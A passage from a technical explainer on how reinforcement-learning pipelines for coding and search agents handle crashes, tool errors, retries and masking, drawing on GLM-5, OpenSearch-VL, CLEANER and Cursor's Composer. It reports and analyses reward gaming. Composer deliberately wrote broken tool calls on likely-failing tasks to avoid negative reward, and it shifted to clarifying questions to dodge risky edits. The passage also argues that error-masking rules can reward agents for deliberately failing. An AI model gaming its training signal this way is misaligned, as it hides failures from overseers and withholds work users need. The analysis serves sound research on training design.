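Repeated episodes add no new information. On a hard task with a success rate of 5%, five attempts include both a success and a failure 23% of the time, compared with 34% for eight attempts. If all five fail, running three new episodes could add a success, which copying can't, but the trainer would have to wait for them. Pu and colleagues let the group shrink instead and compute its mean and standard deviation from the remaining episodes. The GLM-5 Team doesn't say why it refills groups. It may do so to keep each task's weight constant, or because the training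 code expects groups of a fixed size.

### How fault-prone tasks fade from training

In a group of eight, the trainer drops the group if four or more attempts fault. If each attempt faults independently with probability $f$, the chance of this is

$$P_{\text{drop}} = \sum_{k=4}^{8} \binom{8}{k} f^k (1-f)^{8-k}$$

The table compares GLM-5's rule with plain masking, which removes faulted episodes without refilling or dropping groups. A task's weight is the number of episodes it contributes to training, relative to a task that never faults.

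| Fault rate | Chance that the group is dropped | Task's weight under GLM-5's rule | Task's weight under plain masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 94% | 80% |
| 30% | 19% | 81% | 70% |
| 40% | 41% | 59% | 60% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 50% |

Refilling keeps a task close to its full weight when faults are fairly rare. Above a fault rate of about 40%, dropping groups reduces the task's weight more than plain masking would.

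The group size of eight is an assumption. GLM-5's training on mathematics, science and code problems used groups of 32 attempts. At that size, the chance of dropping a group falls from 19% to 1.4% when the fault rate is 30%, but is still 57% when the fault rate is 50%. In larger groups, the chance of a drop therefore rises more steeply as the fault rate approaches 50%.

Faults often cluster because a broken disk image or a network failure can affect every attempt at a task. In the extreme case, all eight attempts in a group either fault or run cleanly together, so the chance of dropping the group equals the fault rate. At a fault rate of 10%, the task then loses 10% of its groups, instead of the 0.5% it would lose if faults were independent.

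As with plain masking, the projects that put the most load on the machines are likely to be the first to become scarce in the training data. A trainer can check for this by counting the dropped groups for each task.

How often the agent tests heavily also affects how many groups the trainer drops. In the earlier example with invented numbers, heavy testing leads to a fault 40% of the time and light testing never does. The trainer drops 5.6% of the groups if the agent tests heavily in half of its attempts, and 41% if it tests heavily in all of them. Excluding crashes favours heavy testing in this example, as masking does. That push weakens as the agent tests heavily more often, because fewer groups remain to train on, but it does not reverse.

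### What the label "sandbox died" leaves open

The rule depends on how well the recorded reasons identify the cause of each failure. The one example *GLM-5* gives is an environment crash, which is a symptom. The recorded reason may be "sandbox died" whether the agent's own test processes or a neighbouring episode used up the memory. If the trainer excludes both crashes, the agent isn't penalized for the one it caused.

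Pu and colleagues point out that blaming the infrastructure for a crash the agent caused makes the group look better than it was. If two of eight attempts succeed, four fail normally and two crash because of the agent, the true success rate is 25%, but excluding the crashes makes it appear to be 33%. The opposite mistake, blaming the agent for a crash the machine caused, adds an undeserved failure, which Pu and colleagues regard as the conservative error.

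On AppWorld, Pu and colleagues' servers score an episode as zero if the agent's own loop or memory use ended it. They exclude it if, for example, another episode was using up the memory, a worker process died, or damage spread from one episode to another. The dead worker process is the most doubtful case, because the agent's code can also kill a process. Pu and colleagues did not count the excluded episodes. They would like to retrain with every excluded episode scored as a failure, which would put an upper limit on the effect of the exclusions, but they have not done so. The size of the labelling error is therefore unknown, even for this fairly careful scheme.

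In their software-repair runs, they gave a reward of −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing patch, and 0 for a patch that failed the tests. This penalty deters deliberate crashes, but it wrongly punishes the agent when the machine caused the crash and the servers did not detect this.

When a fault occurs sometimes shows what caused it. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents inside existing harnesses, fixes the versions of all required software and stops immediately if the set-up fails. The agent cannot have caused such a failure because it has not yet acted. The system also sets a separate time limit for each stage, which helps show whether the set-up, the agent or the grader ran over.

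For crashes later in an episode, the trainer can replay the agent's commands in a fresh sandbox with the same memory limit on an otherwise idle machine. This uses only sandbox time, because the model doesn't generate any new text. If the replay also crashes, that suggests the commands caused the original crash, but how strongly depends on how common agent-caused crashes are. Suppose that a replay reproduces 90% of agent-caused crashes and 10% of external ones, and that the agent causes one crash in ten. Out of 100 crashes, nine agent-caused ones and nine external ones recur, so after one recurrence the probability that the agent was responsible is 50%. If a second, independent replay also crashes, it rises to 90%.

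Zhou and colleagues tested how exact a replay can be. They ran short scripted sequences of actions, stopped the containers at random moments, restored or restarted them, and replayed the remaining actions. In all 593 trials in which the stop interrupted a running sequence, the final files and program state matched those of an uninterrupted run. Real coding episodes are longer and less predictable, and Zhou and colleagues note that an action's effect may depend on inputs that change from run to run, such as the time of day.

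Comparing the attempts within a group takes less compute, because they have already been run. Suppose that four of eight attempts ran the full test suite, three of those four crashed, and none of the others did. If the crashes were random, the chance of all three falling among those four attempts would be $4/56$, or about 7%. The chance of seeing the same pattern in two groups would be about 0.5%. The comparison can show that running the suite raises the risk of a crash, but not whether the memory limit was reasonable. Checking unrelated tasks on the same machine also helps, because several crashes within a minute would suggest that the machine caused them.

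Logs from the host machine are the most direct evidence for memory faults. They can show whether the sandbox exceeded its own limit or the whole machine ran out, and which process was using the memory. They are most useful when every sandbox has its own limit, because otherwise the operating system may kill a small process to make room for a large one. Crash logs don't help identify faults that let the episode continue. For example, GLM-5's rule might not have excluded the episodes with empty observations described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*.

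### Resending a request to the model

A trainer needs to exclude fewer episodes if the system can repair faults while an episode is still running. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues (2025) connected the training library SkyRL to Harbor, a framework that runs agents in sandboxes. They write that some failures call for a retry, others call for masking, and how to treat the rest depends on the training recipe, but they don't say which failures belong in which group. A good first step in deciding is to consider what the failed operation may already have changed.

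Resending a request for the model's next output is the safest kind of retry. For GLM-5, the servers that generate text send regular heartbeat signals to a controlling program. If a server becomes unhealthy, the system shuts it down and removes it from the list of available servers, so retries go to healthy ones. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first restarts a failed server on the same graphics processor. If the server keeps failing, its episodes continue on other servers.

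Neither the failure nor the retry appears in the agent's context. The harness has not yet executed the requested action, so a second request can't duplicate any change to the files. The failure mostly wastes time. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues measured about 30 seconds to detect a failure and another 38.5 seconds to rebuild the server, before it could regenerate the lost text. They keep a standby process ready, which takes over in about a second, and save the generated text every 256 tokens so that the new process can continue it.

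Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning slightly biases the finished responses toward short ones, because long responses are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose half the responses take 20 seconds and half take 200, and a server fails once an hour on average. Failures then interrupt about 0.6% of the short responses and 5.4% of the long ones. If the system samples a new response after each interruption, long responses make up 48.8% of the finished ones instead of 50%. Continuing from the saved tokens avoids this bias.

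Retries can also cause an episode to be discarded as too old. GLM-5's training updates the model while episodes are still running, and the trainer discards an episode if the oldest model version that contributed to it is too far behind the current one, because outdated episodes can destabilise training. A retry makes the episode take longer to finish, so the trainer may discard it even if the retry fixes the fault. This is more likely for episodes that were already long, and a count of crashed sandboxes would not include these losses.

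### Repeating a tool call

Repeating a tool call is riskier because the first call may already have changed something. The system can either show the agent the error and let it decide what to do, or repeat the call without telling the agent.

Prime Intellect's open library verifiers, which developers use to build training environments, takes the first approach in its older interface for tools. According to Prime Intellect's *Faqs*, the library returns errors to the model as tool responses so that it can retry, unless the developer has listed that type of error as ending the episode. The agent can then check whether the first call had an effect before it makes another, and its final reward reflects how well it recovered. Training is still biased against strategies that need many calls, because each fault uses up a turn and some context.

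In July 2026, Prime Intellect previewed a rewritten core for the library that handles temporary infrastructure errors, which developers previously had to handle in their own environments. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* says only that the framework "handles infrastructure errors appropriately" and doesn't list which errors it retries. *Serialize retryable rollout error policy* (rasdani, 2026), a proposed change to the library's code, describes the default as retrying after infrastructure errors and invalid model responses, including empty ones. If that description is right, the default also retries after some faults that the model itself may have caused, and a retry that produces a valid response would hide those faults from training.

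When the system repeats a call without telling the agent, the agent sees only the final result. This is harmless if the call only reads a file, but not if it changes the file. Skipping the call is also unsafe, because the rest of the episode may depend on changes the call made. Zhou and colleagues therefore return the sandbox to a state saved before the interrupted action, restore the matching text, and have the model generate a new action.

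Hidden retries also change what the agent learns about its tools. In the earlier lookup example, the tool worked 30% of the time and the agent's memory was right half the time, so training made lookups rarer. If the system repeats each failed lookup once without telling the agent, and the failures are independent, a lookup succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, so training slightly favours lookups over memory. That is the right lesson if users' systems retry too, but otherwise the agent has learned to rely on a tool that fails 70% of the time. The agent also gets less practice at recovering from brief faults.

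The harnesses used in *ClawGym II* can repeat requests in the background, so the trainer may not detect some retries. When a request fails, the record of the episode may still be incomplete, so the system waits until the record stops changing. If the trainer read it too early, it could miss the retry and score a shorter episode than the one that took place.

### Rerunning or restoring an episode

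If the sandbox is gone, the system can restart the episode in a fresh one. The agent sees nothing of the first attempt, and the new sandbox contains none of the changes made during it. Changes outside the sandbox remain, however. For example, if the agent had already sent a message through a live service, it might send the message again on the second attempt. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by requiring sandboxes that prevent writes to outside systems.

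When Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 1% per step, restarting the affected episodes from scratch lengthened the time to collect a batch by 48.7% on average. Restoring a saved sandbox instead reduced the increase to 1.5%. Saving also takes time, so their system saves the sandbox while the model is writing its next response, and only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected delay. If the next step has a 1% chance of failing and a failure would destroy 300 seconds of work, saving is worth a delay of up to 3 seconds.

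Rerunning episodes after a fault has the same bias as masking them, and it also favours short episodes. With a fault probability of 1% per step, a 20-step episode finishes without a fault 82% of the time and needs about 1.2 starts on average, while an 80-step episode does so 45% of the time and needs about 2.2. If the agent can choose a different approach at each start, some long attempts will be replaced by short ones, and the training data will contain fewer long episodes than the agent originally attempted.

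Restoring a saved sandbox largely avoids this problem, since the agent's earlier choices stay in the episode, but it loses the agent's most recent actions. If the agent ran a command that exhausted the memory, the system returns to a point before that command and the model writes another. The harmful command is missing from the training data, so training does not discourage it, and the sandbox crashes again each time the agent repeats it. Restoring therefore works well for external faults, but a trainer who wants the agent to learn from crashes it causes has to keep a record of them.

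### Repairing the start-up and launching spare episodes

Many faults happen before the agent acts. When Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, training steps with environment failures took 513 seconds on average, compared with 366 seconds for steps without them. In the slower steps, starting the sandboxes took 78% of the time spent collecting episodes. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, long start-up failures occurred in 7 of 60 iterations, mainly because sandboxes could not download their disk images or the network was unstable.

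A system can safely retry a failed start-up because the agent has not yet acted, so retrying cannot favour some of its choices over others. Gao and colleagues mostly removed the need for retries by storing copies of the images close to the machines. More than 99.99% of start-ups then succeeded, and at most ten out of hundreds of thousands were unusually slow. With so few start-up failures left, excluding them rather than retrying them would hardly affect training.

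To reduce the remaining delays, the system can launch more episodes than it needs and cancel the unfinished ones once enough are complete, so slow or broken sandboxes don't hold up the batch. This made collection up to 1.62 times as fast on mathematics tasks with tools.

Keeping the first attempts to finish introduces a bias toward fast episodes, as in the scheduler of Yang, Shi and colleagues. Suppose the system launches twelve attempts at a task, six using quick tests and six running the slower full suite, and keeps the first eight to finish. The kept group may contain all six quick attempts and only two thorough ones. The share of thorough attempts then falls from a half to a quarter, although none of them had a fault. In the production run, the longest episodes had more than 40 times the average number of turns, so early cancellation could remove episodes that are very different from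 the rest.

Gao and colleagues measured how much time the spare episodes saved, but this does not show whether those episodes changed what the agent learned. A trainer could check by letting a random sample of the surplus episodes finish and comparing their rewards with those of the episodes the system kept.

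## How OpenSearch-VL keeps the steps before a run of tool errors

GLM-5's rule excludes an entire episode when its sandbox crashes, including any good steps the agent took before the crash. *OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) keeps such earlier steps in training and sometimes rewards them. It trains agents to answer questions about images by searching the web. In one example, the agent is asked when a bridge in a photograph opened. It crops the picture to a road sign, uses an image search to identify the Kessock Bridge, and finds the year, 1982, with a text search. The search tools run on outside services, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of their training instability to changing search rankings and pages that fail to load.

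### The rule it replaced

OpenSearch-VL builds on the code of *Vision-DeepResearch* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier agent of the same kind. During that agent's training, a few very long episodes held up whole batches. In some, the agent repeated nearly the same text until its context was full. In others, it kept making invalid tool calls until it reached the limit of 50 turns. The trainer therefore stops an episode when it detects repetition or three errors in a row. After an isolated error, the agent gets a message asking it to try again.

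A stopped episode has no answer, so it would receive a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues considered this too harsh because it also penalises correct earlier steps, and they report that it destabilised training. They completely mask these episodes, along with those that exceed the turn or length limit and those that consist mostly of errors, but still count them toward the group baseline.

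OpenSearch-VL does not test the mask on its own. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average score on three benchmarks from 36.9 to 40.0, and episodes became shorter as rewards rose. Endless repetition is also the agent's own doing, so Golubev and colleagues' objection to discarding loops applies here.

### When an episode counts as fatal

Chen and colleagues also use three errors in a row as the threshold, and they call an episode that reaches it fatal. A counter goes up by one after each tool error and returns to zero after any step without an error. Timeouts, malformed requests and arguments that the tool cannot parse all count as errors, regardless of who caused them.

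Isolated faults rarely make an episode fatal. If 5% of calls fail independently, about 0.2% of episodes with 20 calls contain three failures in a row. But in a sample of 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, 47,978 attempts (30%) were fatal. Independent failures would produce that share in 20-call episodes only if about 30% of calls failed. Most fatal episodes therefore probably come from clustered errors, either because a service was down for a while or because the agent kept repeating a mistake. The rule applies to both cases in the same way, although only the outage is an external fault.

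The trainer masks everything from the fatal step $f$ onward. Each token $t$ has a weight in the loss of

$$M_t = g_t \cdot \mathbb{1}[s(t) < f]$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for tool output, and $s(t)$ is the step to which the token belongs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The main text of *OpenSearch-VL* defines $f$ as the first of the three errors, but a formula in the appendix defines it as the third. Under the appendix's definition, the first two failed calls stay in the loss, and training reinforces them whenever the episode has a positive advantage. The first error is therefore the better choice, and the rest of this section assumes it. Chen and colleagues describe fatal episodes as aborted, so if the trainer stops them at the third error, the mask covers only the three failed calls.

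### Partial credit and the one-sided rule

To credit the early steps, the trainer needs a reward that does not depend entirely on the final answer. Chen and colleagues use

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}}\,\big[0.8\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{query}}\big]$$

The format score $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of steps that have the required structure and cause no tool error. The accuracy score $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if GPT-4o judges the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. The search score $r_{\text{query}}$ is a rating between 0 and 1 from GPT-5.4, based on whether the searches were relevant, built on one another and found useful evidence.

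In a fatal episode, $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 0, and the other two scores cover only the steps before $f$. The reward is therefore $0.2\, r_{\text{fmt}}\, r_{\text{query}}$, which is never more than 0.2. The trainer then computes the usual GRPO advantage $\tilde r_i$, counting all episodes, fatal ones included, in the group's mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. The final advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \begin{cases} \tilde r_i & \text{if the episode is not fatal} \\ \max(\tilde r_i,\, 0) & \text{if it is fatal} \end{cases}$$

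The second line is the one-sided rule. Training can reinforce the opening of a fatal episode but never penalise it. Here is an invented group of four attempts at a hard question, with a format score of 1 throughout:

| Attempt | Search score | Reward | Advantage before the rule | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
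| Fatal after good searches | 0.8 | 0.16 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| Fatal after poor searches | 0.2 | 0.04 | −1.09 | 0 |

The group's mean is 0.09. Training makes the good searches more likely even though the agent never gave an answer, and the poor searches don't contribute to the update.

If the first attempt had answered correctly, its reward would have been 0.90 and the mean 0.29. Both fatal attempts would then have been below the mean, with a final advantage of 0. A fatal episode earns at most 0.2, so it can gain credit only if the group's mean is below 0.2. When wrong answers earn 0.10 and correct ones 0.90, the mean is that low only if fewer than one attempt in eight succeeds. The rule therefore mainly rewards good searching on questions that the agent almost never answers correctly. Vision-DeepResearch's reward depends only on the answer, so the rule would have no effect there, because a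 fatal episode would earn 0 and could never exceed the mean.

When no attempt in a group answers correctly, the rewards differ only slightly, so $\sigma$ is small and dividing by it turns a reward difference of 0.07 into an advantage of 1.53. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the OpenSearch-VL model card lists the same baseline as DeepSWE's, the mean of the other attempts. If that model's training run did not also divide by $\sigma$, the third attempt's advantage would still be positive, but only +0.09.

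In the sample of 10,000 groups, 91.8% of the fatal episodes fell below their group's mean, and the rule raised their advantages to 0. The remaining 8.2%, or about 2.5% of all episodes, kept a positive advantage.

Raising so many negative advantages to 0 makes the average advantage positive. The clamped episodes averaged −0.68 before the rule, so the average over all episodes rises from zero to about +0.19. This surplus reinforces whatever behaviour remains in training, as happens when a trainer masks episodes after computing the baseline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but consider it harmless. They correctly point out that it does not change the ranking among non-fatal episodes. They also argue that it comes mainly from episodes with good openings, but under their own formula it comes entirely from fatal episodes below the mean, because those above the mean add nothing to it. Computing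 the baseline from non-fatal episodes only is one alternative they leave for future work.

### What the ablation supports

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on Qwen3-VL-8B after supervised training on episodes from a stronger model. The scores are averages over SimpleVQA, InfoSeek and FVQA, three benchmarks of factual questions about images.

| Training | How a fatal episode affects training | Average score |
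|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | Not applicable | 64.6 |
| Plain GRPO | All steps count | 67.6 |
| Masking whole fatal episodes | No steps count | 67.7 |
| Masking only the later tokens | The opening counts, with a credit or a penalty | 69.1 |
| Masking the later tokens, with the one-sided rule | The opening counts only if it earns a credit | 71.8 |

Masking whole episodes was no better than plain GRPO. It scored half a point lower on SimpleVQA and FVQA but offset this with a higher score on InfoSeek. *Vision-DeepResearch* lacks this comparison, which gives little reason to mask whole episodes, at least on these tasks.

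The other differences help to separate the effect of crediting openings from that of penalising them. If every variant computes its baseline over all episodes, the full method differs from whole-episode masking only in crediting the openings of fatal episodes above the mean, which added 4.1 points. The variant that masks only the later tokens differs from the full method only for fatal episodes below the mean. Without the one-sided rule, it penalises their openings, which lowered the score by 2.7 points. The steps before a run of errors therefore seem to carry a usable signal, most of it in the good openings.

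*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) provides independent evidence that penalties on failed episodes damage tool use. It studies a 3-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with a code tool. Under multi-turn GRPO, the model's accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model without tools. It used the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. Failed episodes contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, so in most batches the total credit on tool calls was negative. In a failed episode, calls that had worked received the same penalty as the mistakes that followed them.

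The gain of 4.1 points is surprisingly large if the credited openings made up only about 2.5% of episodes, as in the sample. It is possible because those openings occur in groups with few or no correct answers, where training otherwise has little to learn from. The gain could also be partly chance. Chen and colleagues ran the ablation on one model size and, citing the cost, report no error bars over several training runs. The InfoSeek score in their main results for the finished 8B model is also lower than the ablation implies, and using it would reduce the three-benchmark average from 71.8 to 71.1. If scores for the same recipe can differ by 0.7 points, the step from 67.7 to 69.1 is weak evidence. The full gain of 4.2 points over plain GRPO is more convincing, although it also depends on how well GPT-5.4 rates unfinished searches.

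### Three errors as a way out

The one-sided rule may also encourage an agent to cause errors deliberately, because an agent that expects a below-average score can avoid the penalty by making three invalid calls in a row. This is an inference from the formulas, as Chen and colleagues do not count deliberate errors.

If two attempts in a group of eight answer correctly and earn 0.90, while the other six answer wrongly and earn 0.10, the mean reward is 0.30 and the advantages are +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If one of the six had made three malformed calls instead of answering, its reward would still be 0.10, but the rule would raise its advantage to 0. The mask prevents training from reinforcing the malformed calls directly. But training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for malformed calls, as in the earlier examples of masking.

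The incentive depends on the agent's chance of success. If it answers with a probability $p$ of being right, its expected advantage is

$$1.73\,p - 0.58\,(1-p)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below the group's success rate of 25%. If an agent can tell that its chance of being right is lower than that, it does better by causing three errors than by answering. Whole-episode masking creates the same incentive. The one-sided rule strengthens it on very hard questions, because the agent keeps its credit for good early searches when it stops with errors. But the agent could keep the same credit by answering at that point, with some chance of being right, so the extra incentive is probably small.

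The training curves are evidence against a severe form of the problem. The full method reached higher accuracy than plain GRPO or whole-episode masking, and its episodes had more turns. A fatal episode has no correct answer, so an agent that often gave up on questions it could solve would have lower accuracy. But if the agent produced errors only when it would otherwise have answered wrongly, accuracy would stay the same and the failed calls would add turns. Chen and colleagues interpret the longer episodes as productive exploration, which may well be right, but the curves fit both explanations.

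One could decide between them by tracking how often the agent makes three malformed calls in a row during training, with and without the one-sided rule, and separately for questions it usually answers and questions it rarely answers. If malformed calls became more common mainly on the hard questions, and only with the rule, the agent would be learning to escape. Timeouts need a separate count, since an outage can cause them too. The sample's 30% share of fatal episodes is not enough to decide, because it combines both kinds of error and gives no trend over time.

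The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar measurement for answers truncated at a length limit. In one run, the trainer left these answers out of both the baseline and the loss. Accuracy among the completed answers rose, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The final recipe did not exclude truncated answers this way. The result may not carry over to OpenSearch-VL, which keeps fatal episodes in its baseline and deals with tool errors instead of length. It does show that a model can improve on the episodes used in training while a growing share of its episodes fail and are excluded.

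The tool server distinguishes timeouts from malformed calls, so a trainer could apply the one-sided rule only to runs of timeouts and let runs of malformed calls receive a negative advantage. This would remove the easiest way for the model to avoid a penalty, but it would again penalise some good steps that came before the errors.

Another option is a correction that the agent can't trigger by failing. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* averages the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group and, if the average is negative, raises each token's advantage by the same amount to make the average zero. Suppose a successful attempt has 20 such tokens with an advantage of +1 and a failed one has 60 with −1. The average is −0.5, so the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. The failed attempt's tool-call tokens keep half their penalty, however the attempt ended. Together with two other changes, this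 correction raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Replacing the errors with corrections

OpenSearch-VL deals with errors that the agent does not overcome. When an agent fixes its error and succeeds, plain GRPO has the opposite problem, because it rewards the failed call along with the fix. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), the share of faulty tool calls in successful episodes fell early in training, then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another.

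In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) respond by rewriting the episode. Their agents solve problems by running Python code. When the code fails, the system shows the agent the error message and gives it up to three tries to correct the code. If a correction runs, the system replaces the failed call and the error with the correction, so the episode looks as if the agent had been right the first time. If the old and new code are at least 50% similar, the mistake was probably small, such as a typing error, and the system keeps the agent's original reasoning. Otherwise, it replaces that reasoning with the reasoning that came with the correction.

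The agent wrote the correction after seeing the error message, which the rewritten episode no longer contains. Xu and colleagues therefore recompute the probability of the corrected code in its new context. But the policy gradient also requires the correction to be sampled from the agent's policy in that context, and it was sampled with the error message present. The method is therefore partly imitation, because the agent learns from code it wrote with more information than the new context provides.

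With a 4-billion-parameter model and its correction system running at test time, CLEANER scored 72.7 on the 2024 AIME and 67.1 on the 2025 one, compared with 66.7 and 59.4 for the same training without rewriting. Without the correction system at test time, CLEANER scored 72.1 and 64.6, so the model had learned most of the improvement, but its 0.2-point gain on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench-v6 disappeared. The difference between the two training methods was much smaller at half the learning rate, where the ordinary run reached 63.3 on the 2025 AIME and CLEANER reached 64.2.

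Unlike masking, CLEANER doesn't let a failing agent avoid a low reward, because a rewritten episode is still rewarded based on its final answer. It also handles brief external faults well. If a call times out and the same code then works, the rewriting has the same effect as a hidden retry.

Its drawback is that the agent sees fewer errors in training and so gets less practice at recovering from them. Zhu and colleagues found that learning to recover is a large part of what multi-turn training teaches. For their 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues rewrote only 70% of episodes and left the other 30% unchanged to preserve the ability to recover. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, avoids the trade-off in its supervised stage. It masks the faulty action but keeps the error message and the recovery, so the model learns to respond to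 an error without learning to make it. OpenSearch-VL also leaves isolated errors in the episode, and each one lowers the format score slightly.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the deleted errors as negative examples. They paired each failed call with its correction and trained the model to prefer the correction. This part of the loss excluded the reasoning before the call. The model became slightly better at repairing code, but its success rate on difficult problems did not improve, and training later collapsed. The researchers suspect that most failed calls came from faulty reasoning, so penalising only the call discouraged complex code without correcting the reasoning.

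## How Composer moved from discarding broken tool calls to scoring them

The formulas behind OpenSearch-VL give an agent a reason to cause errors when it expects a bad score, but nobody measured whether the agents did so. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that its coding model, Composer, did learn to do this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the incident and a second one in which the model avoided a bad score without causing an error.

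### Training on live sessions

Developers mostly train coding agents on simulated tasks. Cursor also trains Composer on its users' sessions, because a simulation can reproduce a user's computer fairly well but not the user's behavior. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on its evaluation suites and deploys it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours.

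Jackson and colleagues think this kind of training is more exposed to exploitation than simulated training, because the model can learn to exploit any flaw in how the production system collects data or converts it into rewards. They also think exploits are harder to hide, because users who are trying to get work done will notice cheating that would only raise the model's score in a simulation. This safeguard works only if the users' dissatisfaction reaches the training data.

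### Broken calls on hard tasks

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call that the editor has to parse. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to write a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them. Cursor then started keeping these examples in training as negative ones.

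Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satisfied user gives a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, and that the trainer subtracts no baseline. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of $2p - 1$. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so a broken call that will be discarded is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 50%. (With a baseline shared across tasks, the break-even point would be where an attempt's expected reward equals the baseline.) If the broken call scores −1 instead, an attempt is better at any $p$ above zero, although the difference is small on nearly hopeless tasks (−0.96 compared with −1 at $p = 0.02$).

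Users who got a broken tool call instead of a working program were probably dissatisfied. But Cursor discarded these examples, so the users' dissatisfaction could not lower the model's reward.

Penalising failed attempts is enough to leave more probability for broken calls, so the model didn't have to plan to break its calls, although Jackson and colleagues write that it did so "deliberately".

The account is a few sentences long and does not give the share of broken calls before or after the change, how long the behaviour lasted, or how the share differed between easy and hard tasks. The last figure would be the most useful, because hard tasks may also need longer and more complicated calls, which break more often even if the model gains nothing from breaking them. If the share of broken calls on hard tasks had risen from version to version and fallen after the change, the incentive would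 be the better explanation. Cursor's engineers probably checked this in their own data, but they published no measurement.

It is also unclear whether a broken call now scores worse than an ordinary failure. Unless it does, the scoring won't deter a model that is certain to fail from making broken calls.

### Questions instead of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward function meant asking never became worse for the model than editing. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function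 to stop it.

Jackson and colleagues plot the share of edits over time but do not explain the quirk or the correction. A baseline that rises as the model becomes more cautious could produce this kind of decline. If the chance of a good edit varies evenly between 0 and 100% across requests, and the trainer leaves questions out of both the loss and the baseline, the average edit at first succeeds half the time. Training therefore discourages edits with a lower chance than that. Once those are gone, the remaining edits succeed 75% of the time on average, so an edit with a 60% chance is now below average and training discourages it too. The model ends up editing only when it is almost certain to be right. If a question instead earned a fixed reward of 0.3 and stayed in training, the model would do best by editing whenever its chance of success was above 30%, and the decline would stop there.

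The model's caution could also inflate one of Cursor's success measures, the rate at which the agent's edits stay in the codebase. If Cursor counts only the edits that the agent makes, an agent can raise this rate by skipping risky ones. In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, live training raised the rate by 2.28% and lowered the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor does not link this test to either incident, and the drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence of a real improvement.

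### Why an invalid call is the agent's own fault

A call is invalid if it names a tool that does not exist or if its arguments do not have the required form. The harness can check both before executing the call, so a full disk or another episode's memory use cannot change the result. Users also encounter invalid calls, and the agent can prevent them by following the format it was given. Scoring them as failures is therefore an easy decision.

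One exception is when a parser truncates a correct call, as happened in ClawGym II. Another is when a service changes its format after the agent has read the description. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models cope with disturbances in tool use, includes an error message that a parameter is no longer valid. An agent that followed the old description did nothing wrong, but a trainer who looks only at the message would penalise it.

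An external crash differs from a broken tool call because the call itself was valid. For example, if Composer searches a codebase while the search service is down and Cursor treats the failed search as a negative example, training discourages searching. If Cursor discards the example instead, the agent cannot exploit this to escape a bad score unless it can cause the outage. The change to Composer's training therefore does not settle how to handle external crashes, which Jackson and colleagues do not discuss.

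Live training also weakens one of the usual arguments for excluding an outage, that users would never encounter it, because the users in these sessions did. That is still no reason to teach the agent to avoid a useful tool.

### Faults in Composer 2's simulated sessions

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated part of a later version's training. Each episode runs in its own virtual machine with tools like those in the editor, and a copy of Cursor's production servers handles tools such as code search. In some cases, the team made the tools check their arguments more strictly in training than in production so that the model would write more precise calls, which means some calls that would work for a user fail in training. The stricter checks are a sensible way to correct the agent's own mistakes, since the agent can always avoid the error.

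The team designed the system to keep running when parts of it fail. Training, sandboxes and text generation are separate services, and the training job survived many partial or complete outages of the other services. The system also saves snapshots of each sandbox's memory. If the training job fails, the system can restore the sandbox and pass it to the grader instead of replaying a long episode. The description of this system does not specify whether Cursor masks, reruns or scores an episode whose sandbox is permanently lost.

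The Composer 2 team tried masking overlong episodes on a small scale, saw no benefit and decided against it. Few episodes exceed the limit anyway, because Composer 2 summarises its earlier work when its context fills up. *rStar2-Agent* reports stronger evidence against masking, from training on mathematics problems with a code tool. Masking truncated answers brought no improvement and led to a larger share of answers being truncated, so the developers went back to giving them a negative reward. Both results agree with kalomaze's argument against masking, at least for endings that the agent itself causes.

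Another part of Composer 2's reward may penalise outages indirectly. The trainer subtracts a penalty for effort,

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

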